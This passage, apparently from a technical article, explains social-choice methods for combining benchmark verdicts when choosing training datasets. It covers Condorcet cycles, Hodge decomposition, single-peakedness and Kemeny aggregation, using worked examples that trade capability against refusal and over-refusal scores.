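As a compromise, the developer can split each win according to how sure they are of it. *AmbiHTMLBench* similarly divides each contest between two systems according to the estimated probability that each is better. If the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as in the noisiest case described earlier, A's leads of 2, 1 and 3 points on the capability benchmarks count as about 0.76, 0.64 and 0.86 of a win. Its losses on safety are nearly certain. B then beats A by about 2.75 to 2.25, so A loses its majority. Splitting wins stops a lead that may be noise from counting as a full win, but it still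 treats a certain loss by 10 points like a certain loss by 28.

### Local stability and shortlists

A further criticism concerns groups of voters with different needs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, studies the ranking on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The paper uses a condition called *local stability*, which a shortlist of *k* candidates meets if no candidate outside it ranks above every member for more than 1/*k* of the voters.

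Their example has six candidates, *a* to *f*. Sixty percent of voters rank them in alphabetical order, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry ranks them alphabetically, so a shortlist of three contains *a*, *b* and *c*. But 40% of voters rank *f* above all three, more than the one third allowed. The researchers also constructed a second electorate with the same pairwise results, in which every voter's favorite is on the shortlist. Bradley–Terry uses only the pairwise results, so it gives the same ranking for both electorates.

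To see whether this could happen in practice, they simulated users of 20 models, with preferences based on LMArena votes in 20 categories of prompts. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for shortlists of the top four and top five models. With more variation, it did so only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation, it never did. Because the users were simulated and the violations were limited to a few shortlist sizes, the results are evidence of a possible problem but don't measure how many real users the leaderboard serves badly.

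The criticism doesn't apply to the final choice of one dataset. With *k* = 1, the condition is that no rival ranks higher for more than 100% of the voters, which is always true.

But developers often use cheap trials to choose a few datasets for a more expensive one, and the condition is helpful there. If six capability benchmarks and four safety benchmarks rank the datasets in opposite orders, a Bradley–Terry shortlist of three would leave out the dataset that is best on all four safety tests, and the developer would never learn how it performs at full size. The developer can check for this without a new model by counting, for each dataset left out, the benchmarks on which it beats everything on the shortlist. The developer then adds the dataset if the count is high or if those benchmarks are among the most important.

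## When majority verdicts form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model always produces a ranking, even when the underlying pairwise majorities form a cycle. Example One has no cycle because A beats both alternatives. A second example shows how ordinary benchmark results can produce a cycle.

### Example Two

In this invented example, a developer uses eleven benchmarks to choose among three candidate datasets, P, Q and R. P is mostly code and mathematics, Q has many refusals of harmful requests, and R has many helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous.

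| Benchmarks | Number | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | P | Q | R |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 | Q | R | P |
| Answering harmless requests (over-refusal) | 2 | R | P | Q |

The pairwise counts are:

| Contest | Capability | Refusal | Over-refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 5–0 | 0–4 | 2–0 | 7–4 |
| Q against R | 5–0 | 4–0 | 0–2 | 9–2 |
| R against P | 0–5 | 4–0 | 2–0 | 6–5 |

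P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever dataset the developer chooses, most of the benchmarks rank some other dataset above it.

Each benchmark ranks the datasets consistently because it gives every dataset a number. If P scores higher than Q and Q scores higher than R, P also scores higher than R. Majority verdicts don't come from a single set of numbers, so they can form a cycle. Here, the capability and over-refusal tests put P above Q, the capability and refusal tests put Q above R, and the two kinds of safety test put R above P. Each benchmark's ranking matches two of the three majority verdicts.

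With these three orders, a cycle occurs whenever each group has fewer than half of the benchmarks. Here the groups have five, four and two, and a majority is six. If the developer added two more capability tests with the same result, P would beat both rivals 7–6 or better. P would also beat each rival 5–4 if the developer had never run the over-refusal tests, even though P's model is the worst of the three at refusing harmful requests. So the absence of a cycle may only mean that the developer left out a group of tests. Giving each group one vote wouldn't remove the cycle, because all three contests would then end 2–1.

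*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single set of scores can reproduce every majority if and only if the majorities do not form a cycle. In Example One, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce every majority, although the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths put B first. No scores can do this in Example Two, because its majorities form a cycle.

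### Measuring the cycle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposes using the *Hodge decomposition* to measure how serious cycles are, which counting them doesn't show. The method splits the margins between candidates into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is purely cyclic.

Let *m*(X, Y) be the number of benchmarks that rank X above Y minus the number that rank Y above X. If each margin were simply the difference between two scores, the margins around any loop would add up to zero, just as the climbs and descents cancel out on a walk that ends where it began. In Example Two, the sum is

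*m*(P, Q) + *m*(Q, R) + *m*(R, P) = 3 + 7 + 1 = 11.

This sum is called the *curl*. With three datasets, the circular part is one third of the curl, or 11/3, for each pair. The rest of each margin follows a ranking.

| Contest | Margin | Circular part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 3 | 3.67 | −0.67 |
| Q over R | 7 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| R over P | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |

The numbers in the last column, which add up to zero, are the differences between scores of 1.33 for Q, 0.67 for P and −2 for R. No other scores give differences closer to the margins by least squares. The squares of the three margins add up to 59, of which the circular part accounts for 40.3, or about 68%, and the ranking part for the other 32%.

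The ranking part puts Q first, although Q loses to P by 7–4. This matches the Borda order, since Q has 13 wins, P has 12 and R has 8. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalization of the Borda count to incomplete data, so on a complete table it isn't independent evidence for Q. The method does add a measure of the part of the margins that no ranking explains, which they call a "certificate of reliability". Here that part is 68%, large enough that the developer shouldn't put much trust in Q's lead.

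Margins can be partly circular even without a cycle. In Example One, the margins around the loop are 1, 5 and −1, and the circular part is 31%. With three datasets, a cycle always puts the circular part above one third, but it can also exceed one third without a cycle. If X beats Y by 3, Y beats Z by 3 and X beats Z by 1, the majorities form a ranking and the circular part is 44%. The developer should therefore look for cycles directly and use the percentage to judge how well any set of scores could describe the margins.

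With nine datasets, the developer can calculate the curl for each of the 84 possible trios. If every pair has been compared, any inconsistency will appear in at least one trio. If some comparisons are missing, every complete trio may be consistent even though a longer loop is not, as in Jiang and colleagues' example with a loop of six.

The developer can also compare datasets by their average difference in score instead of by the number of benchmarks each one wins. If every dataset has a score on every benchmark, the circular part is then always zero, because the average difference between two datasets is the difference between their means. Cycles in such a table therefore arise only when the comparison ignores the size of the gaps. A developer who can justify how many points on one benchmark should offset a point on another can avoid cycles by ranking the datasets by a weighted mean.

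### Trade-offs and noise

The cycle in Example Two comes from a real trade-off. All five capability tests rank the datasets in the same order, which would happen by chance only once in 1,296 times if the datasets were equally good and the tests independent. Training more copies of each model would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove the cycle. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about cycles in general, noting that even one person can have circular preferences when judging by several criteria.

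Noise can also create a cycle where there is really a clear order. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Werewolf, an eight-player game of deception. Eight language models played 31,472 games, and the researchers counted how often each model did better than each other model. The majorities formed a ranking with no cycles. The researchers then drew random samples of the games, with replacement. Samples of the original size contained an average of 0.047 cycles, while samples of 1,000 games contained an average of 2.048. A researcher who had stopped at 1,000 games might have concluded that the models' abilities were intransitive.

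Running more games or more seeds can remove a false cycle. Adding different benchmarks can also remove one, but it can just as easily create a real cycle.

The developer can use the narrowest majority to judge roughly how much noise matters. In Example Two, R beats P by 6–5, so a single reversal would make P the Condorcet winner. Suppose noise has a 10% chance of reversing the order of R and P on each benchmark, independently of the others. P would then come out ahead of R about 32% of the time. P leads Q by 7–4, so with the same chance of reversal, Q would come out ahead about 11% of the time. The trade-off may be real, but the developer can't yet be sure that it is strong enough to produce a cycle.

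Gordienko and colleagues use the gaps between scores for a similar check in *Beyond Arrow*. For each majority in a cycle, they find the smallest gap among the metrics that support it, and the smallest of these three numbers is the cycle's buffer. A cycle with a large buffer will survive small changes in the scores. If the benchmarks have different units, it would be better to divide each gap by its standard error first.

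### How often cycles occur

The same study looks for cycles in HELM, a suite of evaluations that reports several metrics for each model, using results from 57 subjects in MMLU. On the Formal Logic questions, it found this one:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Running time, in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
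| Output length, in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. All three margins are equal, so the circular part accounts for 100% of them.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics. With 22 models and six metrics, there are 1,540 trios of models and 20 trios of metrics, so each subject had about 30,800 chances to produce a cycle.

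Another of their results is more useful to a developer, who compares one set of candidates on one set of benchmarks. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and checked each combination on every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. The majorities formed a ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random verdicts. The share of cases with a ranking depended heavily on the metrics. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy, 99.94% with two of accuracy and one of efficiency, and 80.84% with one of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles are evidently rare unless the metrics measure several things that conflict. None of these metrics measures safety, but a table with capability, refusal and over-refusal tests is probably more like the last group than the first.

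Cycles also matter less to a developer who needs only one dataset, because they may involve only lower-ranked candidates. Gordienko and colleagues checked for this in three collections, two of which (PMLB and OpenML) compare ordinary classifiers rather than language models.

| Collection and metrics | Cases | Majorities form a ranking | Condorcet winner exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (accuracy, running time, output length) | 4,731 | 81% | 84% |
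| PMLB (accuracy, two kinds of robustness) | 63 | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML (accuracy, training time, prediction time) | 80 | 50% | 76% |

Half of the OpenML cases had no complete majority ranking, but about half of those still had a clear winner.

In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no cycles. They asked four language models to judge how firmly Japanese companies had committed themselves in 253 answers to investors. The voters were 45 ways of running and scoring this test, each combining one of five versions of the instructions, one of three temperature settings (which control randomness in the output) and one of three metrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the Condorcet winner. This is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because all 45 voters used the same questions and four models make only four trios. The other three models were also too close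 to separate reliably, so their order may be partly due to chance.

The study is more informative about poor metrics. When the researchers added two metrics that had failed their quality checks, Bradley–Terry and the Borda count ranked the bottom two models in different orders. One metric gave a score of 0.91 to a program that always chose the most common label, and the other depended on a category with two examples. As shown earlier, the two rules should agree on a complete table, so the difference probably comes from how ties were handled. Before choosing between rules that disagree, a developer should check whether a few uninformative benchmarks are causing the disagreement.

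The probability of a cycle also depends on the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues consider judges who each draw a whole ranking at random, where every ranking has a nonzero probability. With at least three judges, as the number of candidates grows, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 1 and the probability that a Condorcet winner exists approaches 0, though slowly. With three judges, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* candidates.

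Real benchmarks agree with each other much more than random judges do. In HELM, with nine models and three metrics, the majority verdicts formed a ranking in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random judges. Still, cycles should be more common with nine candidate datasets than with three. None of these studies compares training datasets, so the frequencies are only a rough guide.

### Single-peaked verdicts

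Cycles can't occur when verdicts are *single-peaked*, which is common. Verdicts are single-peaked if the developer can arrange the datasets along a line so that every benchmark's scores rise to one peak and then fall, or only rise, or only fall. The peaks may be in different places, but all benchmarks must share the same arrangement.

Mixtures that differ only in their share of safety data might fit this description. For example, if the share rises from 0% to 5%, 10% and 20%, capability might fall and refusal of harmful requests might rise with each increase, while scores on a third benchmark might peak at 5%. Datasets that differ in several ways, like P, Q and R, are less likely to fit on one line.

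The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the verdicts are single-peaked and the number of voters (here, benchmarks) is odd, the majorities form a ranking. When the benchmarks are ordered from left to right by their peaks, the dataset at the middle benchmark's peak, M, beats every other dataset. Any rival to the left of M scores lower than M on the middle benchmark and on every benchmark to its right, which together make a majority. The same argument works for rivals to the right. The developer can then remove M and repeat the argument with the remaining datasets until the ranking is complete.

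With three datasets, the verdicts are single-peaked exactly when one dataset never comes last. In Example One, B is never last, so the verdicts are single-peaked with B in the middle. A is first on three of the five benchmarks, so it is the median peak and wins. In Example Two, R is last on capability, P on refusal and Q on over-refusal, so no ordering of the datasets makes the verdicts single-peaked.

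Gordienko and colleagues tested this condition on the same 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The verdicts were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%), but the share depended heavily on the type of metric. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the condition held on every subject in 411 of 415 combinations (99%). This is to be expected, since the four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer. When at least one metric measured efficiency, the condition held on every subject in 1,015 of 3,071 combinations (33%).

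The result also depends on how the researchers broke ties. They did so alphabetically and got an overall figure of 41%, but random tie-breaking gave about 30%.

Verdicts that are not single-peaked can still produce no cycle. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% of individual cases were single-peaked, but the majorities formed a ranking in 81%. A developer who only wants to know whether there is a cycle should therefore count the majorities. The single-peaked condition is more useful for planning, because it suggests that trials that vary one ingredient at a time will be easier to interpret than trials of unrelated datasets.

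### Breaking the weakest link

A developer who has to choose despite a cycle can ignore the narrowest majority. A method called *Ranked Pairs* does this systematically. It accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In Example Two, it accepts Q over R (by 7) and P over Q (by 3), then skips R over P (by 1). The result is P, Q, R, which is also the Kemeny ranking.

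Skipping the narrowest majority makes sense if that majority may be due to noise, but is harder to defend if the trade-off is real. Here, the six benchmarks that rank R above P are the six safety tests, so skipping this majority means siding with the five capability tests against every test of refusal and over-refusal. The margin is only 1 because the developer happened to run six safety tests and five capability tests.

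Adding similar tests can also change the choice. Suppose the developer adds two refusal tests that give the same result as the existing four. P now beats Q by 7–6, Q beats R by 11–2, and R beats P by 8–5. The cycle remains, but P's win over Q is now the narrowest of the three. Ranked Pairs therefore gives Q, R, P, which moves P from first place to last.

### Reporting a tied set

Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking first for a dataset that beats every other, even if the rest of the ranking contains cycles. If there is none, they suggest reporting the *Smith set*, the smallest group in which every member beats every candidate outside it. In 18 of the 19 OpenML cases without a winner, the Smith set was smaller than the full set of candidates.

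In Example Two, the Smith set contains all three datasets, so it doesn't help the developer choose between them. It would help if there were six other datasets that lost to P, Q and R, since the developer could drop those six and use the remaining compute to test the three further.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing from the set according to the application's priorities, such as by picking the most accurate model. Another option is a safety floor, and any floor that excludes exactly one of the three datasets breaks the cycle. If P fails a floor for refusing harmful requests, Q beats R by 9–2. If Q fails a floor for over-refusal, R beats P by 6–5. If R fails a minimum for capability, P beats Q by 7–4. The developer needs to set the floors before seeing the verdicts, because it would be easy to justify any of the three datasets afterwards.

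### Abstaining from a comparison

In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) propose declining to rank candidates when the voters disagree too much. Their method sorts the candidates into tiers and makes no claim about the order within a tier. The user sets a limit τ, below one half, on the share of voters that any comparison between tiers may overrule.

The developer draws an arrow from dataset X to dataset Y if more than a share τ of the benchmarks rank X level with or above Y. Two datasets go into the same tier if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. The arrows between tiers determine their order. A lower τ produces more arrows and therefore fewer, larger tiers.

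In Example Two, the arrows from P to Q, from Q to R and from R to P are present for every permitted value of τ, so all three datasets always share one tier. This follows from a general theorem in the paper. If one candidate beats all the others by a majority, it is alone in the top tier once τ is high enough. Otherwise, the top tier always has at least two members. Adding a candidate can merge tiers but cannot reverse the order of two existing candidates.

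Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of preferences, including law school rankings and people's tastes in sushi. With τ as high as possible, it found a single winner in four of the five sets and a complete ranking only for sushi. That ranking required a τ of 0.48, so some of its comparisons went against nearly half the voters. Stanford and Yale shared the top tier of law schools. When the researchers removed or reversed 10% of the individual preferences, none of the method's comparisons changed direction. With the Borda count, an average of 1.6% of the law school comparisons changed direction after removals and up to 3.7% after reversals.

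Part of this stability comes from leaving most pairs unranked. For a set of 175 computer science departments, even the most detailed version had only three tiers and left 95.5% of the pairs unranked. The tiers can also hide agreement. In Example One, B beats C on all five benchmarks, but for any τ below 0.4 the method puts A, B and C in one tier, because the benchmarks disagree about how A compares with each of the others. From 0.4 upwards, it gives the full order A, B, C, which contradicts both safety tests. A developer should therefore check for dominated datasets separately.

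After abstaining, the developer still has to train the final model on something. But abstaining keeps people from mistaking the choice made by a cycle-breaking rule for a finding about the datasets. In Example Two, the developer could then decide openly how much capability to give up for better refusals. The developer could also mix P, Q and R into a fourth candidate, though its results would be hard to predict without training a model on it and running all eleven benchmarks again.

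## Kemeny aggregation

The majorities in Example Two form a cycle, so every ranking of P, Q and R contradicts at least one of them. *Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking that disagrees with the benchmarks as little as possible. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed it in 1959, and it is now one of the best-known ways to combine rankings.

### Kendall tau distance and the Kemeny ranking

The rule needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The *Kendall tau distance* is the number of pairs of datasets that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, P, Q, R and Q, R, P both place Q above R, but they disagree about P and Q and about P and R, so their distance is 2. With *m* datasets, the distance is 0 for identical rankings and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 for opposite ones. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalized distance, which runs from 0 to 1. (Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement introduced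 earlier, is 1 minus twice the normalized distance.)

Let *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ be the verdicts of *n* benchmarks, and let *d* be the Kendall tau distance. The *Kemeny ranking* is the ranking *r* that minimizes

K(*r*) = *d*(*r*, *v*₁) + *d*(*r*, *v*₂) + … + *d*(*r*, *v*ₙ).

K(*r*) is the number of pairwise verdicts that *r* contradicts. The developer can therefore calculate it from the pairwise counts alone, by adding up, for each pair, the benchmarks that disagree with *r*. If some benchmarks matter more than others, each one gets a weight *w*ᵢ and the sum becomes

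K(*r*) = *w*₁*d*(*r*, *v*₁) + *w*₂*d*(*r*, *v*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*d*(*r*, *v*ₙ).

Kemeny aggregation can give some benchmarks more weight than others, so a test of weapons-related requests could count three times, for example. The weighted rule is still ordinal, since a loss by 28 points on that test would count the same as a loss by one.

### The two examples

Three datasets have six possible rankings. In Example Two, eleven benchmarks each compare three pairs of datasets, giving 33 pairwise results. The table shows how many of these results each ranking contradicts.

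| Ranking | P and Q | Q and R | P and R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Q, R, P | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Q, P, R | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| R, P, Q | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| P, R, Q | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| R, Q, P | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |

Kemeny's rule chooses P. The Borda count chooses Q, by 13 points to 12, and so does the Bradley–Terry model. Kemeny's rule treats Q's 9–2 win over R differently from the other two methods. The Borda count adds all nine wins to Q's total, which is enough to put Q ahead of P. Under Kemeny's rule, the nine wins only favor rankings that place Q above R. The ranking P, Q, R already does that, so the wins give Q no advantage over P.

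In Example One, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 pairwise verdicts, and the ranking B, A, C contradicts 5. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses A, the Condorcet winner.

Changing the weights can change these results abruptly. With the three orders in Example Two, the Kemeny ranking is always the order given by the group of benchmarks with the most weight, even if that group has less than half of the total. The five capability tests therefore determine the whole ranking. If each refusal test counted for slightly more than 1.25 capability tests, the four refusal tests would determine it instead, and P would drop from first to last.

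### The axioms of Young and Levenglick

Two arguments set Kemeny's rule apart from the many other ways to break a cycle. The first is a proof by Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, that it is the only rule with three properties:

- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all candidates alike, so renaming the datasets changes only the names in the result.
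- *Consistency*: if two separate sets of benchmarks each lead to the same ranking, the two sets together also lead to that ranking. If some rankings tie, the combined result consists of the rankings that both sets have in common.
- *The Condorcet property*: if X beats Y by pairwise majority, the ranking never places Y immediately above X. If X and Y tie, swapping them when they are neighbors gives an equally good ranking.

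Kemeny's rule has the third property because swapping two neighbors changes the order of only that pair, so if the majority favors the swap, the swap reduces the number of contradictions. A Condorcet winner must therefore come first, since otherwise it could move up past the dataset directly above it. Proving that no other rule has all three properties is harder. An early step in the proof shows that any such rule can use only the pairwise margins, so it can't take into account which benchmarks make up a majority.

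Neutrality is hard to object to here. Consistency is less clearly useful, because it applies to whole rankings and the developer only needs the dataset in first place. It guarantees that if the developer runs half of the benchmarks now and half later, and both halves produce the same ranking, all the benchmarks together will produce that ranking too.

The difference can change the choice. Suppose the developer in Example Two has a second suite of 16 benchmarks. Six give the order P, R, Q, five give R, Q, P and five give Q, P, R. Kemeny's rule ranks the datasets P, R, Q on this suite, so P comes first on both suites. On all 27 benchmarks together, however, Q beats P by 14–13 and R by 14–13, so Q is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule chooses it. This doesn't violate consistency, because the two suites agreed on the winner but not on the full ranking.

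Young and Levenglick show that Kemeny's rule shares this problem with every rule that picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and still makes a choice when there isn't. All of these rules can be inconsistent in their choice of winner. The rules that are always consistent are the *scoring rules*, which give points for each place in a verdict and add them up. The Borda count is one of them, so a developer who finds consistency persuasive and needs only one dataset has a reason to prefer it to Kemeny's rule.

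The Condorcet property is the most doubtful of the three for benchmarks. In Example One, it requires A to come first because of three small leads on capability. A developer who thinks B is clearly the better choice there has already rejected the property, so the theorem gives them no reason to use Kemeny's rule.

### The most probable true ranking

The second argument treats the verdicts as evidence. Suppose that the datasets have a true order and that each benchmark puts any given pair in the right order with probability *p*, which is the same for every pair and every benchmark and is greater than one half. Suppose also that the errors are independent. If *r* is the true order and there are *N* pairwise verdicts in all, the probability of the observed verdicts is proportional to

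*p*^(*N* − K(*r*)) · (1 − *p*)^K(*r*).

Each additional contradiction replaces a factor of *p* with the smaller factor 1 − *p*. The probability is therefore highest for the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest contradictions. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits the rule to Condorcet, who proposed a statistically correct way to find the most likely ranking almost two centuries before Kemeny.

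With *p* = 0.6, the verdicts in Example Two are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as probable if the true order is P, Q, R as if it is Q, R, P. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, P, Q, R has a probability of 52% given the verdicts. Adding the probabilities of the two orders that start with each dataset gives P a 55% chance of being the best, Q 39% and R 6%.

The most probable ranking doesn't always begin with the dataset most likely to be best. Young notes that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, and Example Two shows how. The two rankings with Q first contradict 14 and 15 verdicts, while the two with P first contradict 12 and 19. If the benchmarks are only slightly better than chance, each extra contradiction lowers a ranking's probability only slightly, and Q's two rankings are together more probable than P's two. When *p* is below about 0.544, the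 likelihood argument therefore favors Q, the Borda winner, as the best dataset.

The argument also assumes that all verdicts are equally reliable. If they aren't, the right weight for a verdict is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a verdict that is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. In Example One, with the probabilities estimated earlier for the noisiest scores, the weights of A's three capability leads add up to about 3.5, while B's 10-point lead on S2 alone has a weight of about 8.5. The weighted rule therefore chooses B, even without counting S1. The calculation is only an illustration, because these probabilities concern which dataset is better on each benchmark, not overall. But it shows that the choice of A depends on treating a one-point lead as no less reliable than a 28-point lead.

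### Whether safety and capability share one true order

As with Condorcet's jury theorem, the assumption that there is one true order fits benchmarks that measure the same thing, such as three arithmetic tests, but not a mix of capability and refusal tests. In Example Two, more questions would only measure refusals more precisely, and P would still come last.

The rankings are also evidence against the premise. If the true order were P, Q, R, the error rate that best fits the data would give each benchmark a 12% chance of producing the order Q, R, P. If the errors were independent, all four refusal tests would produce that order about twice in 10,000 tries. A developer could check any table this way by seeing whether the disagreements are scattered, as noise would be, or concentrated in one type of benchmark.

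There may be a single correct ranking of the datasets, based on how good a model each would produce for users and the public, all things considered. Even if every benchmark is a rough guide to that ranking, the benchmarks' errors would not be independent. A capability test would tend to overrate any dataset that improves capability at the expense of safety, and four more capability tests would overrate it too. The majority would then mainly reflect which kind of test the developer had more of. The developer would also need some reason to think that each test puts pairs of datasets in the correct overall order more than half the time, which is difficult to establish without already knowing that order.

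The likelihood argument therefore supports using Kemeny's rule only within a group of similar benchmarks, for example to get one capability order from five capability tests. The developer can then decide between capability and safety in some other way.

### Finding the Kemeny ranking

For a handful of datasets, a computer can try every ranking. Five datasets have 120 rankings, and nine have 362,880. Dynamic programming, which builds the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller groups, works for up to about twenty candidates. In one recent test, it took less than half a second for 18 candidates.

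Often no search is necessary. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) notes that if the majorities form a ranking, that ranking is also a Kemeny ranking. More generally, the paper states that if every dataset in one group beats every dataset in another, the whole first group ranks above the second in every Kemeny ranking. If P, Q and R each beat all six other datasets, for example, the developer can rank the two groups separately, checking 6 + 720 rankings instead of 362,880. To choose a single dataset, the developer only needs to check the six rankings of P, Q and R.

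For larger problems, the usual approach is integer programming. Let *x*(X, Y) be 1 if the ranking places X above Y and 0 if it doesn't, and let *n*(Y, X) be the number of benchmarks that rank Y above X. The program minimizes the sum of *x*(X, Y) · *n*(Y, X) over all ordered pairs, subject to

*x*(X, Y) + *x*(Y, X) = 1 for every pair, and

*x*(X, Y) + *x*(Y, Z) + *x*(Z, X) ≤ 2 for every three datasets.

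The first condition requires an order for each pair, and the second rules out cycles. Nine datasets need only 36 conditions of the first kind and 168 of the second, a very small problem for modern software.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, even with only four voters, so no known method is fast for every large set of candidates. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* points out that finding only the winner is NP-hard too. Researchers are still looking for shortcuts. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025), for example, gives ways to reduce the number of rankings to search. The difficulty matters when ranking thousands of web pages, but a developer who trains a separate model on each candidate dataset will run out of compute for training long before there are enough datasets to make the ranking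 hard to find.

### Ties between very different rankings

Two rankings can tie for the fewest contradictions and still have little in common. If the developer adds one more refusal test to Example Two, with the same result as the other four, the rankings P, Q, R and Q, R, P each contradict 14 verdicts. P is first in one and last in the other. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) uses such ties to show how sensitive the rule can be. A single voter can determine which of the tied rankings wins by swapping two neighboring candidates.

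Even without a tie, a little noise may change the result. In the original Example Two, the first ranking contradicts 12 verdicts and the second contradicts 14. If noise reversed the order of P and Q on one capability test, both would contradict 13. Software that returns only one ranking would break this tie by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order, and the developer might never know there was a tie. It would be better to list every ranking within one or two contradictions of the best, which takes almost no extra work when there are only a few datasets.

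### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Researchers have also developed approximate methods for large or incomplete tables. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, each candidate gets a rating, and the ratings determine the ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, start from the fact that counting contradictions is a step function. The count changes by a whole number when two ratings cross and stays constant otherwise, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. They replace the step with a smooth curve. If a voter ranks X above Y and the ratings are θ_X and θ_Y, the penalty is

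1 / (1 + e^((θ_X − θ_Y)/τ)),

where τ sets how gradual the curve is. The penalty is close to 0 when X's rating is well above Y's and close to 1 when it is well below.

The Bradley–Terry model also penalizes ratings that contradict the verdicts, but its penalty keeps growing the further the ratings move in the wrong direction. In the new method, the penalty levels off at 1, so one verdict can't count for much more than one contradiction. Lanctot and colleagues prove that when the total penalty is the lowest possible, a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating allowed. One of their test cases has the same pattern of votes as Example One. Elo, a rating system based on the Bradley–Terry model, ranked the candidate with the most wins first, while the new method ranked the Condorcet winner first.

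The method can get stuck before it reaches the lowest penalty, so the researchers compared it with exact Kemeny rankings on 865 sets of real votes with two to ten candidates. They grouped the sets by number of candidates, and each group's average normalized distance from the exact ranking was between 0 and 0.043. The average was highest for six candidates, where 0.043 amounts to about two thirds of one pair out of 15. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method put it first in at least 94% of cases in each group. With more than 500 candidates, it did so in only 56% of cases.

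The method is more useful when results are missing. In simulated tournaments with 20 players, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. The researchers also tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, with 52,958 players. On games held back for testing, its rankings got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs per game wrong, a modest improvement on Elo's 8.34. A developer with only nine datasets and a complete table has a far smaller problem and no reason to approximate.

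### An exact method for some cyclic tables

CloseSort, introduced in *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026), finds the exact answer by sorting, even when there are cycles. It works only if each candidate can be represented as an arrow in a plane, with coordinates (*x*, *y*), so that the evidence for candidate *i* over candidate *j* always equals *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ (that is, the table of evidence has rank two). The paper measures evidence by log-odds, but the same calculation works with majority margins.

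Every table with three candidates qualifies. In Example Two, the margins are 3 for P over Q, 7 for Q over R and 1 for R over P. The arrows (0, 1) for P, (−3, 0) for Q and (1, −7/3) for R reproduce all three. The developer then adds a closing arrow, (2, 4/3), so that the four arrows sum to zero. Counterclockwise from the closing arrow, the order is P, Q, R, which is the Kemeny ranking.

This works because the arrows, laid end to end, form a closed polygon. Twice its area equals the total margin in favor of a ranking, and the area is largest when the arrows are in order of angle. The geometry also gives the gap between the best and second-best rankings. In Example Two, the gap is two contradictions, the difference between the 12 and 14 in the table.

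With more than three candidates, real tables seldom fit exactly, so CloseSort becomes an approximation. It was tested on 3,600 small comparisons in which an AI judge scored seven language models on five questions. About 35% of the comparisons contained a cycle, though with only five questions many of the cycles may be noise. On comparisons with a cycle, CloseSort's shortfall from the best possible ranking was 44% smaller than the Borda count's, but two older voting rules did better than CloseSort on comparisons without one. For 18 candidates, CloseSort was 8,407 times as fast as dynamic programming, which saves less than half a second.

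### An early use on language benchmarks

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing average benchmark scores with Kemeny's rule. They collected more than 270,000 scores, including results for 105 systems on the nine tasks of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and for 15 systems on XTREME, a multilingual one. They compared the ranking by average score with one based on how the systems ranked on each task.

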